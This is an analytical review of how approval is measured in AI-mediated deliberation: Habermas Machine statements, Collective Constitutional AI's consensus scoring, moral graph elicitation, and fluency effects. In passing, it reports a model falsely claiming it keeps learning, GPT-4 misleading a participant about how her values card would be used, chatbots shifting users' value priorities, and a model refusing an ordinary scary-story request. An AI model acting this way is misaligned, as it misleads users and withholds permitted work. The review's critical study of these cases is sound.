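A professional mediator might not have done much better under these rules, though. Colin couldn't ask Dev what he meant, meet Ruth privately to find out what she would accept, or test an idea on the group before writing it down. The experiment limited human mediators to what the machine can do, which is read five short opinions and turn them into a paragraph. This is the right design for comparing how well they write that paragraph, but it provides very little evidence about who would be better at helping five people through an argument.

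According to the LessWrong explainer, people liked the Habermas Machine's statements more than the human mediators' statements, but the machine increased agreement within groups by only about as much as the mediators did. Someone who mainly wants to bring a group together would therefore have little reason to choose the machine for its quality, but might still choose it because it is faster.

Tessler and colleagues write that the main opportunity lies in deliberation that is quick, fair and scalable, not in "potentially 'superhuman' mediation". On this view, the 56% doesn't need to be higher. If a machine can match an amateur's statement in a few seconds, a city could run a thousand groups at once without finding a thousand mediators.

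The comparison also depends on whether participants could tell which statement the AI wrote. The instructions in the 2022 study warned that the statements might be a mixture of human opinions and text from an algorithm. Participants in the 2024 experiment who expected such a mixture could have tried to guess which was which. Someone who distrusts AI might then rate the smoother paragraph lower, while someone who thinks machines are neutral might rate it higher. The 56% reflects preferences about the texts alone only if participants didn't know, and couldn't easily guess, who had written them.

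### Later comparisons

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison, either with professional mediators or with a newer model in place of the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues report that they replicated their findings in the virtual citizens' assembly, but the assembly result they describe in their 2026 account is that groups shifted towards shared positions on certain topics. This replicates the machine's effect on opinions but does not show again that it outperforms human writers.

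The gap is more serious because the Habermas Machine uses fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, described in the 2026 account as "relatively small and dated". Current models write much better, so a new experiment might well find a larger difference in quality ratings. A larger difference in endorsement is less certain, because endorsement depends on choosing a position the members will support. When the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and far larger model, to predict participants' rankings, it did worse than their small reward model.

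Some studies comparing AI and human mediators on other tasks have measured outcomes rather than approval. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 26 of 55 disputes with an AI mediator ended in impasse (47.3%), compared with 29 of 50 with a human mediator (58.0%) and 54.3% with no mediator. With so few disputes, the gap of 11 percentage points between AI and human mediators could easily be due to chance. The study also found evidence that the AI helped control negative emotion and increased the two sides' combined gains where a deal could benefit both. These results are encouraging for AI mediation in general, but bargaining over a dispute is quite different from drafting a statement on the voting age.

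The 2024 comparison can't show whether participants would have been just as happy without a mediator, because every participant saw a mediator's statement. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compared groups of three with and without an AI facilitator as they discussed how to divide money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with no facilitator and 4.5 with each of two styles of AI facilitation, and people felt heard to almost exactly the same degree. Someone who saw only the scores from groups with a facilitator would probably have credited the facilitator for them.

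Small studies won't settle how AI mediators compare with human ones. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for a simulated conflict between roommates by talking to an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes, then rated their trust in the mediator and their own readiness to negotiate. With 20 students in one condition and 18 in the other, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, and it would almost certainly miss an advantage as small as the one in the 2024 experiment.

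Some newer work evaluates group statements without asking people. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) cite the Habermas Machine's win over human mediators and describe a public platform where AI agents write and rank statements on behalf of absent users. To compare ten ways of producing a group statement, they had two language models score the results from ten deliberations for how representative and how actionable they were. No method scored highest on both. Users can correct what their agents submit, but the scores don't include human approval, so they don't show whether participants would prefer any of these statements to one written by a human mediator.

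## Votes across opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI

In Collective Constitutional AI, people propose sentences for a constitution, and the researchers use participants' votes of approval to decide which ones to include.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this screen had produced more spam and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues don't think the screen biased the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required much more than having heard of a chatbot, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in the technology.

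These participants submitted 1,127 statements. Huang and colleagues (2023) say the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements without Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and rules that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes of "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 per person seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.) A typical participant voted on about one in seven of the remaining statements.

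### How the score works

To choose among the statements, the researchers used group-aware consensus, a score they took from Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*. Software first sorts participants into opinion groups, using only their votes. It places each person on a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike sit close together, then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two. The score for a statement is a product:

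Group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The score is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, both agree with the statement. It ranges from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in both groups does.

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that multiplying the groups' shares of "agree" votes guards against the tyranny of the majority, because even a small group that unites against a statement can keep the statement's score low. The project estimates each share by adding 1 to the group's "agree" votes and dividing by the group's total votes plus 2, so a statement with no votes starts at one half. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the share as much as a "disagree" vote does.

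Polis put 708 people in group A and 386 in group B. These add up to more than 1,002, probably because the published picture of the groups uses the raw data from before the researchers removed invalid participants. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. Here is how four invented statements would do:

| Agreement in group A (708 people) | Agreement in group B (386 people) | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
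|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | No |
| 83% | 83% | 83% | 0.69 | No |
| 73% | 100% | 83% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

A statement with 95% support in group A and 60% in group B fails, although 83% of all participants agree with it, because the product of the two groups' support is 0.57, below the threshold of 0.723. If both groups support a statement equally, each needs just over 85% support, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.7225.

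A statement with 73% support in one group and 100% in the other passes, while one with 83% in both fails. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging* that this is a general property of multiplying the groups' levels of support. Suppose that one group has 70% of the participants, the other has 30%, and 60% of everyone agrees with a statement. Equal support in both groups gives a score of 0.36. The highest possible score, 0.43, requires support from everyone in the smaller group and only 43% of the larger one. The product in effect counts pairs of supporters from different groups, and each supporter in the smaller group usually belongs to more of these pairs. Remesh, another deliberation platform, uses the lowest share in any group as the score, so for a given level of overall support it favours equal agreement.

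The number of groups also affects the score. If the software had split group A in two, every statement that only part of group A supported would have scored lower, because the product of the two new groups' support rates would be less than their average. With 86% support in each of three groups, the score is 0.64, and reaching 0.723 would take about 90% in each.

Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single grouping, since it can miss other important divisions among the participants. To score a statement, they propose checking how well it does among the supporters and opponents of each of the other statements, then averaging the results. In their experiments, this approach was also much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method, which matters when most people have voted on only a seventh of the statements.

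### Where the cut-off came from

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took public statements in order of score until they had 95 ideas from those too. The last statements they took scored about 0.723, so that threshold doesn't reflect a view of how much approval is enough. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length and density because they weren't sure the training method would work otherwise, and they say there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

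This was a sensible engineering decision, but it means that whether a statement passed depended partly on how many ideas Anthropic's staff had written down. The threshold was also high. The average score was 0.64 and the median 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below it. The Computational Democracy Project describes 70–80% support across all groups as the kind of result the score should favour, but a statement with 80% support in both groups would have scored 0.64 and failed.

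Chance also affected which statements near the threshold passed. If votes had been spread evenly, each statement would have received about 139, including about 49 from group B. For a statement with true support of 86% in both groups, the estimated score would typically be off by about 0.05, roughly three times the margin by which its true score clears the threshold.

### Does the rule favour vague statements?

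Klingefjord and colleagues, who developed moral graph elicitation as an alternative, list six comments that Collective Constitutional AI supposedly identified as shared values, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". They ask whether everyone who votes for such a comment has the same value in mind.

Most of these six examples don't support their criticism of the rule, because the rule didn't select them. Neither of the two I just quoted appears in the final constitution, and Huang and colleagues list a third, "AI should not give advice", among the statements that failed for lack of agreement. Only one of the six, about being unbiased and stating proven facts, clearly contributed to a principle.

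The constitution in Collective Constitutional AI includes some vague principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and others favoring the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or "more convenient". It's easy to see how such principles reach 85% agreement in both groups, since each voter can fill in the meaning. Other principles are fairly specific, such as those requiring the model to ask for clarification when a question is unclear and to resist tricks like a user's claim that it is in training mode.

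The researchers' seed statements allow a rough test of what the selection rule removes. The researchers started the process with 21 of these statements as examples for participants, and had marked eight as potentially controversial. At least nine of the other thirteen reappear in the constitution, but only one of the eight, which opposes endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart there. "The AI should act in support of democracy" is missing, although it is no vaguer than the seed about respecting human rights, which was included. This suggests that the selection rule mainly removes statements people dispute, and keeps vague ones if nobody objects to them. Some specific but uncontroversial seeds are missing too, including one against posing as a professional adviser, so precision may also make a statement less likely to be included.

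The seeds also make it less clear that the public wrote this constitution, because participants were approving some rules that the developers had suggested. Nine uncontroversial seeds reappeared in the public constitution. The researchers had based five of them, and the seed about conspiracy theories, on Anthropic's constitution, which accounts for some of the roughly 50% overlap in concepts between the two documents. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

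Huang and colleagues take the high scores as a sign of real common ground. On their polarisation index, where 0 means that everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. If nobody passes, that is a split of about 87% to 13%. But they acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, which could produce the same votes as deeper agreement. Since the data are public, someone could have raters score all 275 statements for specificity and check whether the more specific ones did worse.

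### From approved sentences to a constitution

The researchers changed many of the statements after participants had approved them. Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. One participant had proposed that the AI should give balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum", which became "all sides of a situation" after merging. A person could support the first version but worry that the second would give equal time to claims such as that the earth is flat.

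Merging also creates combinations that nobody voted on. One principle is to choose the response that most encourages the common good, inspires "robust peaceful dialogue" and helps communities flourish. It combines three separate statements. If 86% of participants agreed with each of three statements, as few as 58% might agree with all three, because the 14% who didn't agree could be different people for each statement.

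Merging also affects emphasis. Many participants' statements demanded objectivity, and the researchers reduced ten of them to four principles, partly to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. In their 2023 account, they concede that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and say they aren't sure they chose correctly.

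The researchers then reworded the statements as instructions for comparing responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turns a requirement into a comparison, and the more respectful of two responses may still be rude. The final document had 75 principles, and participants never said which should take priority when two conflict. One principle is to choose the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another is to choose the response that is "least scary".

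During training, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle. A vague principle leaves most of that choice to the grader. For example, if the public approves the principle "the most good qualities", the grader still has to determine which qualities count as good.

### Who judged the trained model

Neither of the project's two accounts reports that participants rated the finished constitution or the model trained on it. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They compared the two models with each other and with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model.

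The human judges were paid US raters from the Surge AI platform. They talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred at each turn, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Huang and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. On helpfulness, the public model scored 6 and the Anthropic-constitution model 8, each with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the raters had no clear preference.

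The result on harm is harder to interpret. The two models scored 0 and 22, a gap that corresponds to one model winning about 53% of the time. The 2024 paper calls this difference barely statistically significant, while the 2023 account reports no significant difference. The paper also labels the scores "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters thought safer.

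The two models showed little difference in ability on automated tests. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics problems. But it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution emphasises.

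Anthropic says in its policy memo on the project that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences" in a model's behaviour. The bias result gives this some support, but the 2023 account describes it as the only clear difference in the tests, and a small one. The result is also evidence about the constitution's content, and a small committee that cared about accessibility might have written principles with the same effect.

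On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted this, since many had asked for impartiality. The result shows that a model can follow the public's rules without sharing the public's opinions, so testing for one is a poor way to test for the other.

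### Whether models follow the principles

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. As preliminary evidence, they offer example conversations using prompts that two of them designed to bring out differences. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, in line with the principle about being "least scary", while the other model wrote one. People who voted against a scary AI may have been thinking of threats, and might not have expected the model to refuse to write ghost stories.

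Another prompt asked whether the model could learn new things. The public model replied that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve" and got smarter with more data. Huang and colleagues count this as agreement with a principle about learning from mistakes. But the reply is misleading, because the model doesn't keep learning from its conversations, and the same constitution includes several principles about telling the truth. The other model gave a more accurate answer. So a response can follow one principle that participants approved while violating several others.

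Some principles may have had little effect. The researchers used the same set of training prompts for both models, and in their 2023 account they call this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied adherence more directly. They first had a language model use 185 principles, one at a time, to choose between responses in pairs that people had already compared. Positively worded principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", produced choices closer to people's own than negatively worded ones did. The researchers then trained models on constitutions and tested them against individual principles, with an untrained model as the baseline. In these tests, however, the trained models did well on negative principles and poorly on positive ones.

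More than half of the public constitution's principles are positive, so if this finding carries over, the model may have followed many of them poorly even though they had passed a demanding vote. It may not, because Kyrychenko and colleagues trained their models for safety and started from a different constitution. Their pool of principles also included a selection of participants' original statements instead of the public constitution, which they excluded because researchers had modified what participants wrote.

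The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, a later framework for groups that want to shape their own model, still uses group-aware consensus to choose principles. Organisers who use it could check the later steps by showing the same voters both the refusal to tell a scary story and the story itself, then asking which response they had meant to vote for.

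## Judgements of wisdom and fairness in moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues designed moral graph elicitation to find out what each person means before anyone votes, because people voting on the same sentence may read it differently. Participants express approval at three points. Each participant first accepts or corrects a values card that a language model has written about her. She then judges whether fictional people who moved from one value to another became wiser. Afterwards, she answers survey questions about whether the process represented her and whether her value ended up in a fair place.

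The trial's main results come from its survey, in which 89.1% of the 500 American participants felt well represented and 89% thought the moral graph was fair even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, and the researchers chose prompts that would divide participants. Each participant picked one of three: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, the researchers note that Republicans and Democrats kept their different views about abortion but agreed about what a chatbot should take into account when somebody asks about it.

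### Approving a card about oneself

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, conducted the interviews, asking participants what ChatGPT should consider when answering the prompt. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask for a story from their own life or about a person they admired. The aim was to collect "attentional policies", the things a person attends to when making a choice, and to keep those that matter to the person for their own sake. GPT-4 then wrote these up as a card, which the participant could ask it to change. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

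Many participants probably approved a card that GPT-4 had first written for somebody else. Before showing a new card, the software looked for a similar one already in the pool. If a language model judged that both expressed the same value, the participant saw the older card and said how well it represented them. The final graph had 85 distinct values, or about one for every six participants, and 95% felt that the shared card represented them well. A graph of common values needs shared wording, so this result supports the method. It is less clear evidence that the interview captured each person's own values, since a card that suits six people may be general enough to suit many more.

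In one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full, a Christian participant first wrote that abortion is murder. GPT-4 eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She liked it only for Christian users, because she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it stood. She said no. GPT-4 then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value.

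The card has no such restriction. GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading, because the researchers wanted to train one model for people of every outlook. The participant rejected the card as a rule for everyone and accepted it as a rule for herself, but it entered the graph as a value for everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to something more personal. It did, but a count of approvals would still have included hers. We can't tell from a single transcript how common such cases are.

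People can also be impressed by an AI's account of them and still object to parts of it. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to text a chatbot for a month and then spend two hours examining what an AI had inferred about their values. By the end, thirteen were convinced that AI can understand human values. But participants also objected when the AI read too much into what they had happened to say, missed cultural nuance or relied on stereotypes. Participants in the moral graph process could ask for changes to their cards, but the whole process took a median of 15 minutes, so they had much less time to notice such faults.

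The interview could even change the values it is meant to record. For *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 200 US adults advised people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help participants think without naming any values or recommending a decision. A control group read fixed AI-written considerations instead. On a questionnaire straight afterwards, those who had chatted gave more priority to personal concerns, such as their own success, relative to concern for others. The shift was about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with the control group, and it had almost vanished by the next task. Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict whose priorities had shifted.

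An interview about one's values is a different task, so the same shift may not occur. But participants in the moral graph trial approved their cards at the end of a chat, when any temporary effect would be strongest. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71% of them said the process clarified their thinking, though someone whose priorities had just shifted might say the same. Researchers could check whether the approval lasts by showing people their cards again a week later. OpenAI, which funded the trial, reported that many teams in the same grant programme found public views changed often.

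### What the survey measured

The question about representation was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as agreement. The question combines the values participants submitted with those they voted for, so a participant who loved her own card but thought little of the values she voted on had to give a single rating for both.

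Klingefjord and colleagues also used a language model to rate how ideological each person's first message was, and found no correlation between this rating and how well represented the person felt. They take this as a sign that the interview gets past slogans to people's real values. But when nearly everyone gives a high answer, there is little variation for anything to correlate with. The same pattern would also appear if the cards were mild enough for anybody to accept.

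Dropout is unlikely to explain the 89.1%. If that figure excludes the 3% who never reached a card, and all of them would have answered no, including them would lower it only to about 86%. The effect of people who reached a card and gave up later is harder to estimate. Edelman's early list of evaluation questions, in *Democratic Process Analysis Questions*, included whether people lost motivation, got confused or dropped out, but the text of the published paper gives no figures for these.

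The 89% for fairness is less clear, because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in three ways:

- In the abstract, it is the share of participants who thought the final graph was fair.
- In the results, it is the share who agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it beside a wiser and a less wise neighbour.
- In an appendix, it is how often people whose value had lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own.

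Calling a result fair is very different from changing one's mind about it. If others voted Ruth's value less wise than its neighbour, she could call its position fair because everyone's judgement counted equally, and still think the others were wrong. Only the appendix describes people changing their minds, and the researchers rely on that version when they argue that the process protects against ideology. The appendix also describes a different group, counting only people whose value lost. The description in the results is the most detailed, so it is probably the safest guide to what participants answered. Even then, "the final graph" didn't exist until the last votes were in. Either the researchers went back to people later, in which case we would need to know how many replied, or most participants judged an unfinished graph.

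Klingefjord and colleagues compared the moral graph process with two consultations they ran on Polis, each with 300 people representative of the US. One repeated the Collective Constitutional AI exercise with 25 of its seed statements. The other used the abortion prompt, with 25 opening messages from the moral graph interviews as seeds. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant survey question.

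The comparison with Polis makes it less likely that participants were just being polite, because Polis users could have been polite too, but it doesn't show which part of the process participants liked. Moral graph participants had a private conversation with an attentive chatbot and then read polished cards and stories, while Polis users clicked through short comments, which on the abortion prompt were other people's unedited first reactions. The item about values "you submitted" also suits the moral graph better, since everyone who completes an interview submits a value, but a Polis user can vote without writing anything. A comparison that kept the interview and replaced only the wisdom votes with ordinary ones would have been much more informative.

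The survey also found that 70.3% of participants had learned something about other people's values and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. Respect is one of the outcomes that Sætra wanted researchers to measure. But these participants never met and knew one another through text that GPT-4 had written, so its phrasing may account for some of the respect.

The participants also had not used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the next stage, Klingefjord planned to train such a model and have crowd workers evaluate it. His closing note on the grant reports no results, and no later study appears to have shown a model trained on this graph to the people who made it.

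### Whether "wiser" means more than "better liked"

The wisdom votes are meant to show more than which value people prefer. Each participant judged whether the characters in three stories had become wiser. If most voters agreed that a character had and few thought the opposite, the judgement became an edge in the graph, a link from the less wise value to the wiser one in a particular context.

Some of the results suggest that participants understood the difference. For the parenting prompt, they judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, but they didn't rank it above or below fostering a healthy family environment. A popularity contest would normally have produced a winner there too. In other cases, a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values, but both judged the same third value wiser than their own. The third value may have been wiser because it balanced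 both sides' concerns, but two people can also just like a third option better.

The stories are the method's weak point. GPT-4 looks for pairs of values where one could be a wiser version of the other, then writes a story that makes the move seem like a gain in wisdom. In the published example, the narrator used to force himself through routines and felt "exhausted and uninspired", until a talk with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research. Most readers would say he became wiser, but they might only mean that he is better off. It would be easy to write the opposite story, about someone who abandons one hobby after another until a strict teacher gets him to practise. The boy in the prompt, who spends all his time at his computer, may not lack curiosity anyway.

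This affects how to read the agreement among voters. In the Institute's first report, 71 possible edges had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped only two for disagreement about direction. If participants saw each pair in a story that ran only one way, much of that agreement could come from the story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real changes of mind from participants' own chats instead. The Institute also hopes that a future superintelligent AI could add values to the graph for humans to check, provided that it can't invent reasoning that "sounds good" for any change whatsoever. The trial didn't test whether GPT-4 could already do this.

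The wording of the cards may also affect voters' judgements. When presenting the work, Klingefjord and colleagues said that a card's title and summary are generated and "not super important", because the card's meaning is in its attentional policies. But voters see the whole card, and a title like "Igniting Curiosity" is attractive even before they read the policies listed under it. Experiments on fluency can test whether smooth or appealing wording raises approval in general.

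Another result is hard to reconcile with participants paying careful attention to context. In an extra step, they saw a mixture of cards from their own prompt and the other two, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply to their own. They chose cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but we would expect the same numbers if people selected cards they liked the sound of, whatever the prompt was. Participants turned down more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't approving everything. The software had also picked cards similar to each participant's own, which may have filtered out those that fitted badly.

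### Whether experience rose to the top

The most ambitious claim about the wisdom votes is that they identify expertise without anyone defining the experts in advance. According to the abstract, the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the evidence is one value from one prompt. A language model found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants expressed 20 distinct values, most commonly "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. Informed Autonomy rose in the ranking as the researchers added more votes.

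Informed Autonomy rose in the ranking by PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A value gets credit from each value that people judged less wise than it, and more credit if that value has a lot itself. Suppose 40 people judge B wiser than A, and 10 other people judge C wiser than B. B has the most direct votes, but C comes first in a simple version of PageRank because it receives B's credit. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. When they ranked values by direct votes instead, Informed Autonomy ranked slightly lower.

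The method can lift a value that only a few people recognise as wise, but it can also magnify a few votes on a persuasive story, since those 10 people decided the winner. If GPT-4 often chose Informed Autonomy as the value that its characters grow into, that value would collect links from many others, regardless of who first expressed it. There is some reason to suspect such a bias. When Yun and colleagues had an AI predict people's values from their chats, it overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. The study used different conversations for a different purpose, so it shows only that such a bias is plausible.

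Informed Autonomy is also only one example. It was the most common of the 20 values, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how the other 19 fared. If experience makes a value rise, values from people who had faced the decision should generally have done better than values from people who hadn't. The Christian participant who wrote about murder told GPT-4 that she had once thought she was pregnant and that she would have had an abortion, so she arguably has the experience the researchers were looking for. But voters judged another value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", wiser than hers.

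## Whether approval follows fluent wording

Language models wrote the cards and stories in the moral graph study and the group statements in the Habermas Machine studies. If people approve of a text partly because it reads well, some of the approval in these studies is a response to the prose rather than to the values or positions it expresses.

Psychologists usually explain the effect by how easy the text feels to read. Clear print, familiar phrases and having met the same sentence before all make reading easier. Readers notice the ease but not its cause, and when asked whether the text is true, they take the ease as a sign that it is. This is often sensible, since people probably repeat true claims more often than false ones, but it misleads readers when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the print.

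Good wording affects some kinds of approval more legitimately than others. Participants rated the writing quality of statements from the Habermas Machine's predecessor, so those who gave a clear statement a high rating were following the instructions. But if Ruth changes her endorsement rating from "somewhat disagree" to "neutral" because the paragraph flows nicely, her answer is a worse guide to what she thinks about the voting age. Clear wording can also make an endorsement rating more accurate, because someone who misreads a clumsy draft may reject a compromise that she would have accepted if she had understood it.

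### Experiments on ease and truth

In an early experiment, described in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Blue and red statements were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students judged the easier statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones about as often as chance.

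Later work casts doubt on the effect of colour. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on a 2008 experiment. That experiment had suggested that easy-to-read statements seem true when they suddenly follow hard-to-read ones. In the new studies, participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours changed how easy the text was to read. But participants didn't judge those statements true any more often, with or without a sudden switch. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

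Group statements differ in wording, not colour, so experiments that change the sentence itself are more relevant. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people are more likely to believe a concrete sentence, such as "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", than an abstract one, such as "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". Both sentences are false, because Lessing wrote the play. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment in two studies, each with about five times as many people. They used translations of the original statements and some new ones, and one of the original researchers advised them.

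The effect size, Cohen's dz, is the average difference between a person's ratings of concrete and abstract sentences, divided by how much that difference varies between people. The last column converts dz into the share of people who would rate the concrete sentences higher, assuming the differences follow a bell curve.

| Study | People analysed | Effect (dz) | 95% interval | Would rate concrete sentences higher |
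|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wänke, original | 46 | 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 68% |
| Henderson and colleagues, in person | 246 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 | 53% |
| Henderson and colleagues, online | 220 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 | 54% |

The results of both new studies are compatible with no effect. The studies were large enough to have a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original, so chance is unlikely to explain the null results.

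The evidence for repetition is more extensive. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, collected 182 studies with 31,184 participants on people's tendency to rate statements as more truthful when they have seen them before. An earlier meta-analysis had put the average effect at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). The effect can even extend to claims that contradict the original. In one experiment, people who had read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open were later more likely to accept that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed.

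Some members may accept a group statement because it repeats points they have just written and so sounds familiar. But familiarity doesn't easily explain the last choice in a Habermas Machine session, where participants in the three main groups of studies chose the revised statement over the earlier winner 64% to 68% of the time. They had already read the earlier winner at least twice, once to rate it and once to criticise it, and had seen less of the revised statement, so familiarity should have favoured the earlier one.

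Zhang and Schwarz (2020), in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, studied a kind of repetition that may be especially common in AI-written text. They suspected that a new claim would seem truer if it used word combinations readers had often seen elsewhere. In a collection of about six billion words from online newspapers and magazines, they found that phrases like "more than" usually come before large numbers (median 90) and phrases like "less than" before small ones (median 18). People were slightly faster at classifying a percentage as large or small when it followed the expected kind of phrase (d = 0.20).

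To test belief, the researchers first asked 29 online workers to estimate figures such as the percentage of US tax returns that the tax authority audits. They then showed 329 other people claims that the true figure was more or less than the median estimate. If wording made no difference, about half of the participants should have accepted each claim, because half of the estimates fall on either side of the median. But people were more likely to accept claims with familiar phrases, such as "less than 5%", than claims with unfamiliar ones, such as "more than 5%".

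Language models learn to write by predicting which words usually come next, so they probably use many familiar word combinations. An amateur mediator like Colin, writing under time pressure, may use fewer. Zhang and Schwarz's result gives some reason to think that this difference could raise approval of the machine's text, though they tested short factual claims about numbers, and readers had little besides the wording to judge by.

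Members of a Habermas Machine group have much more to judge a statement by, because they usually already have an opinion about the question. When Bakker and colleagues asked participants for their positions in 2022, only about 5% of the answers were at the neutral midpoint. Ruth is unlikely to give up her view of the voting age because a sentence was easy to read. Fluency probably influences her more on the parts of a statement she hasn't thought about, such as a claim that starting with local elections would make the change easier to reverse.

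Smooth prose might also make readers less critical. Alter and colleagues found that people reasoned more accurately when they read problems in a difficult font, which suggests that difficult reading makes people think harder. But according to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, other researchers have had difficulty replicating this result. So we shouldn't assume that Ruth would have examined the statement more carefully if Colin had written it badly.

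The evidence for most of these effects is weaker than the early experiments suggested, but the AI's lead over human mediators was small too. Its odds ratio of 1.36 for endorsement is equivalent to roughly 0.17 standard deviations, so a modest wording effect would be enough to produce it. The effects in the concreteness studies look too small for this, especially since Henderson and colleagues averaged each person's answers over 52 statements, which makes a slight tendency easier to see than in a single rating. But they changed only a few words in each sentence, whereas a whole paragraph by a language model may differ from an amateur's in dozens of ways.

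### Longer answers

Length affects readers differently from fluency. A longer statement takes more effort to read, but it can look more thorough and include more points that somebody will like.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the preference for length in data that developers had used to train language models. In about 19,600 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, human judges chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the longer of two technical answers had more upvotes 59.6% of the time. These preferences are modest and partly reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more information.

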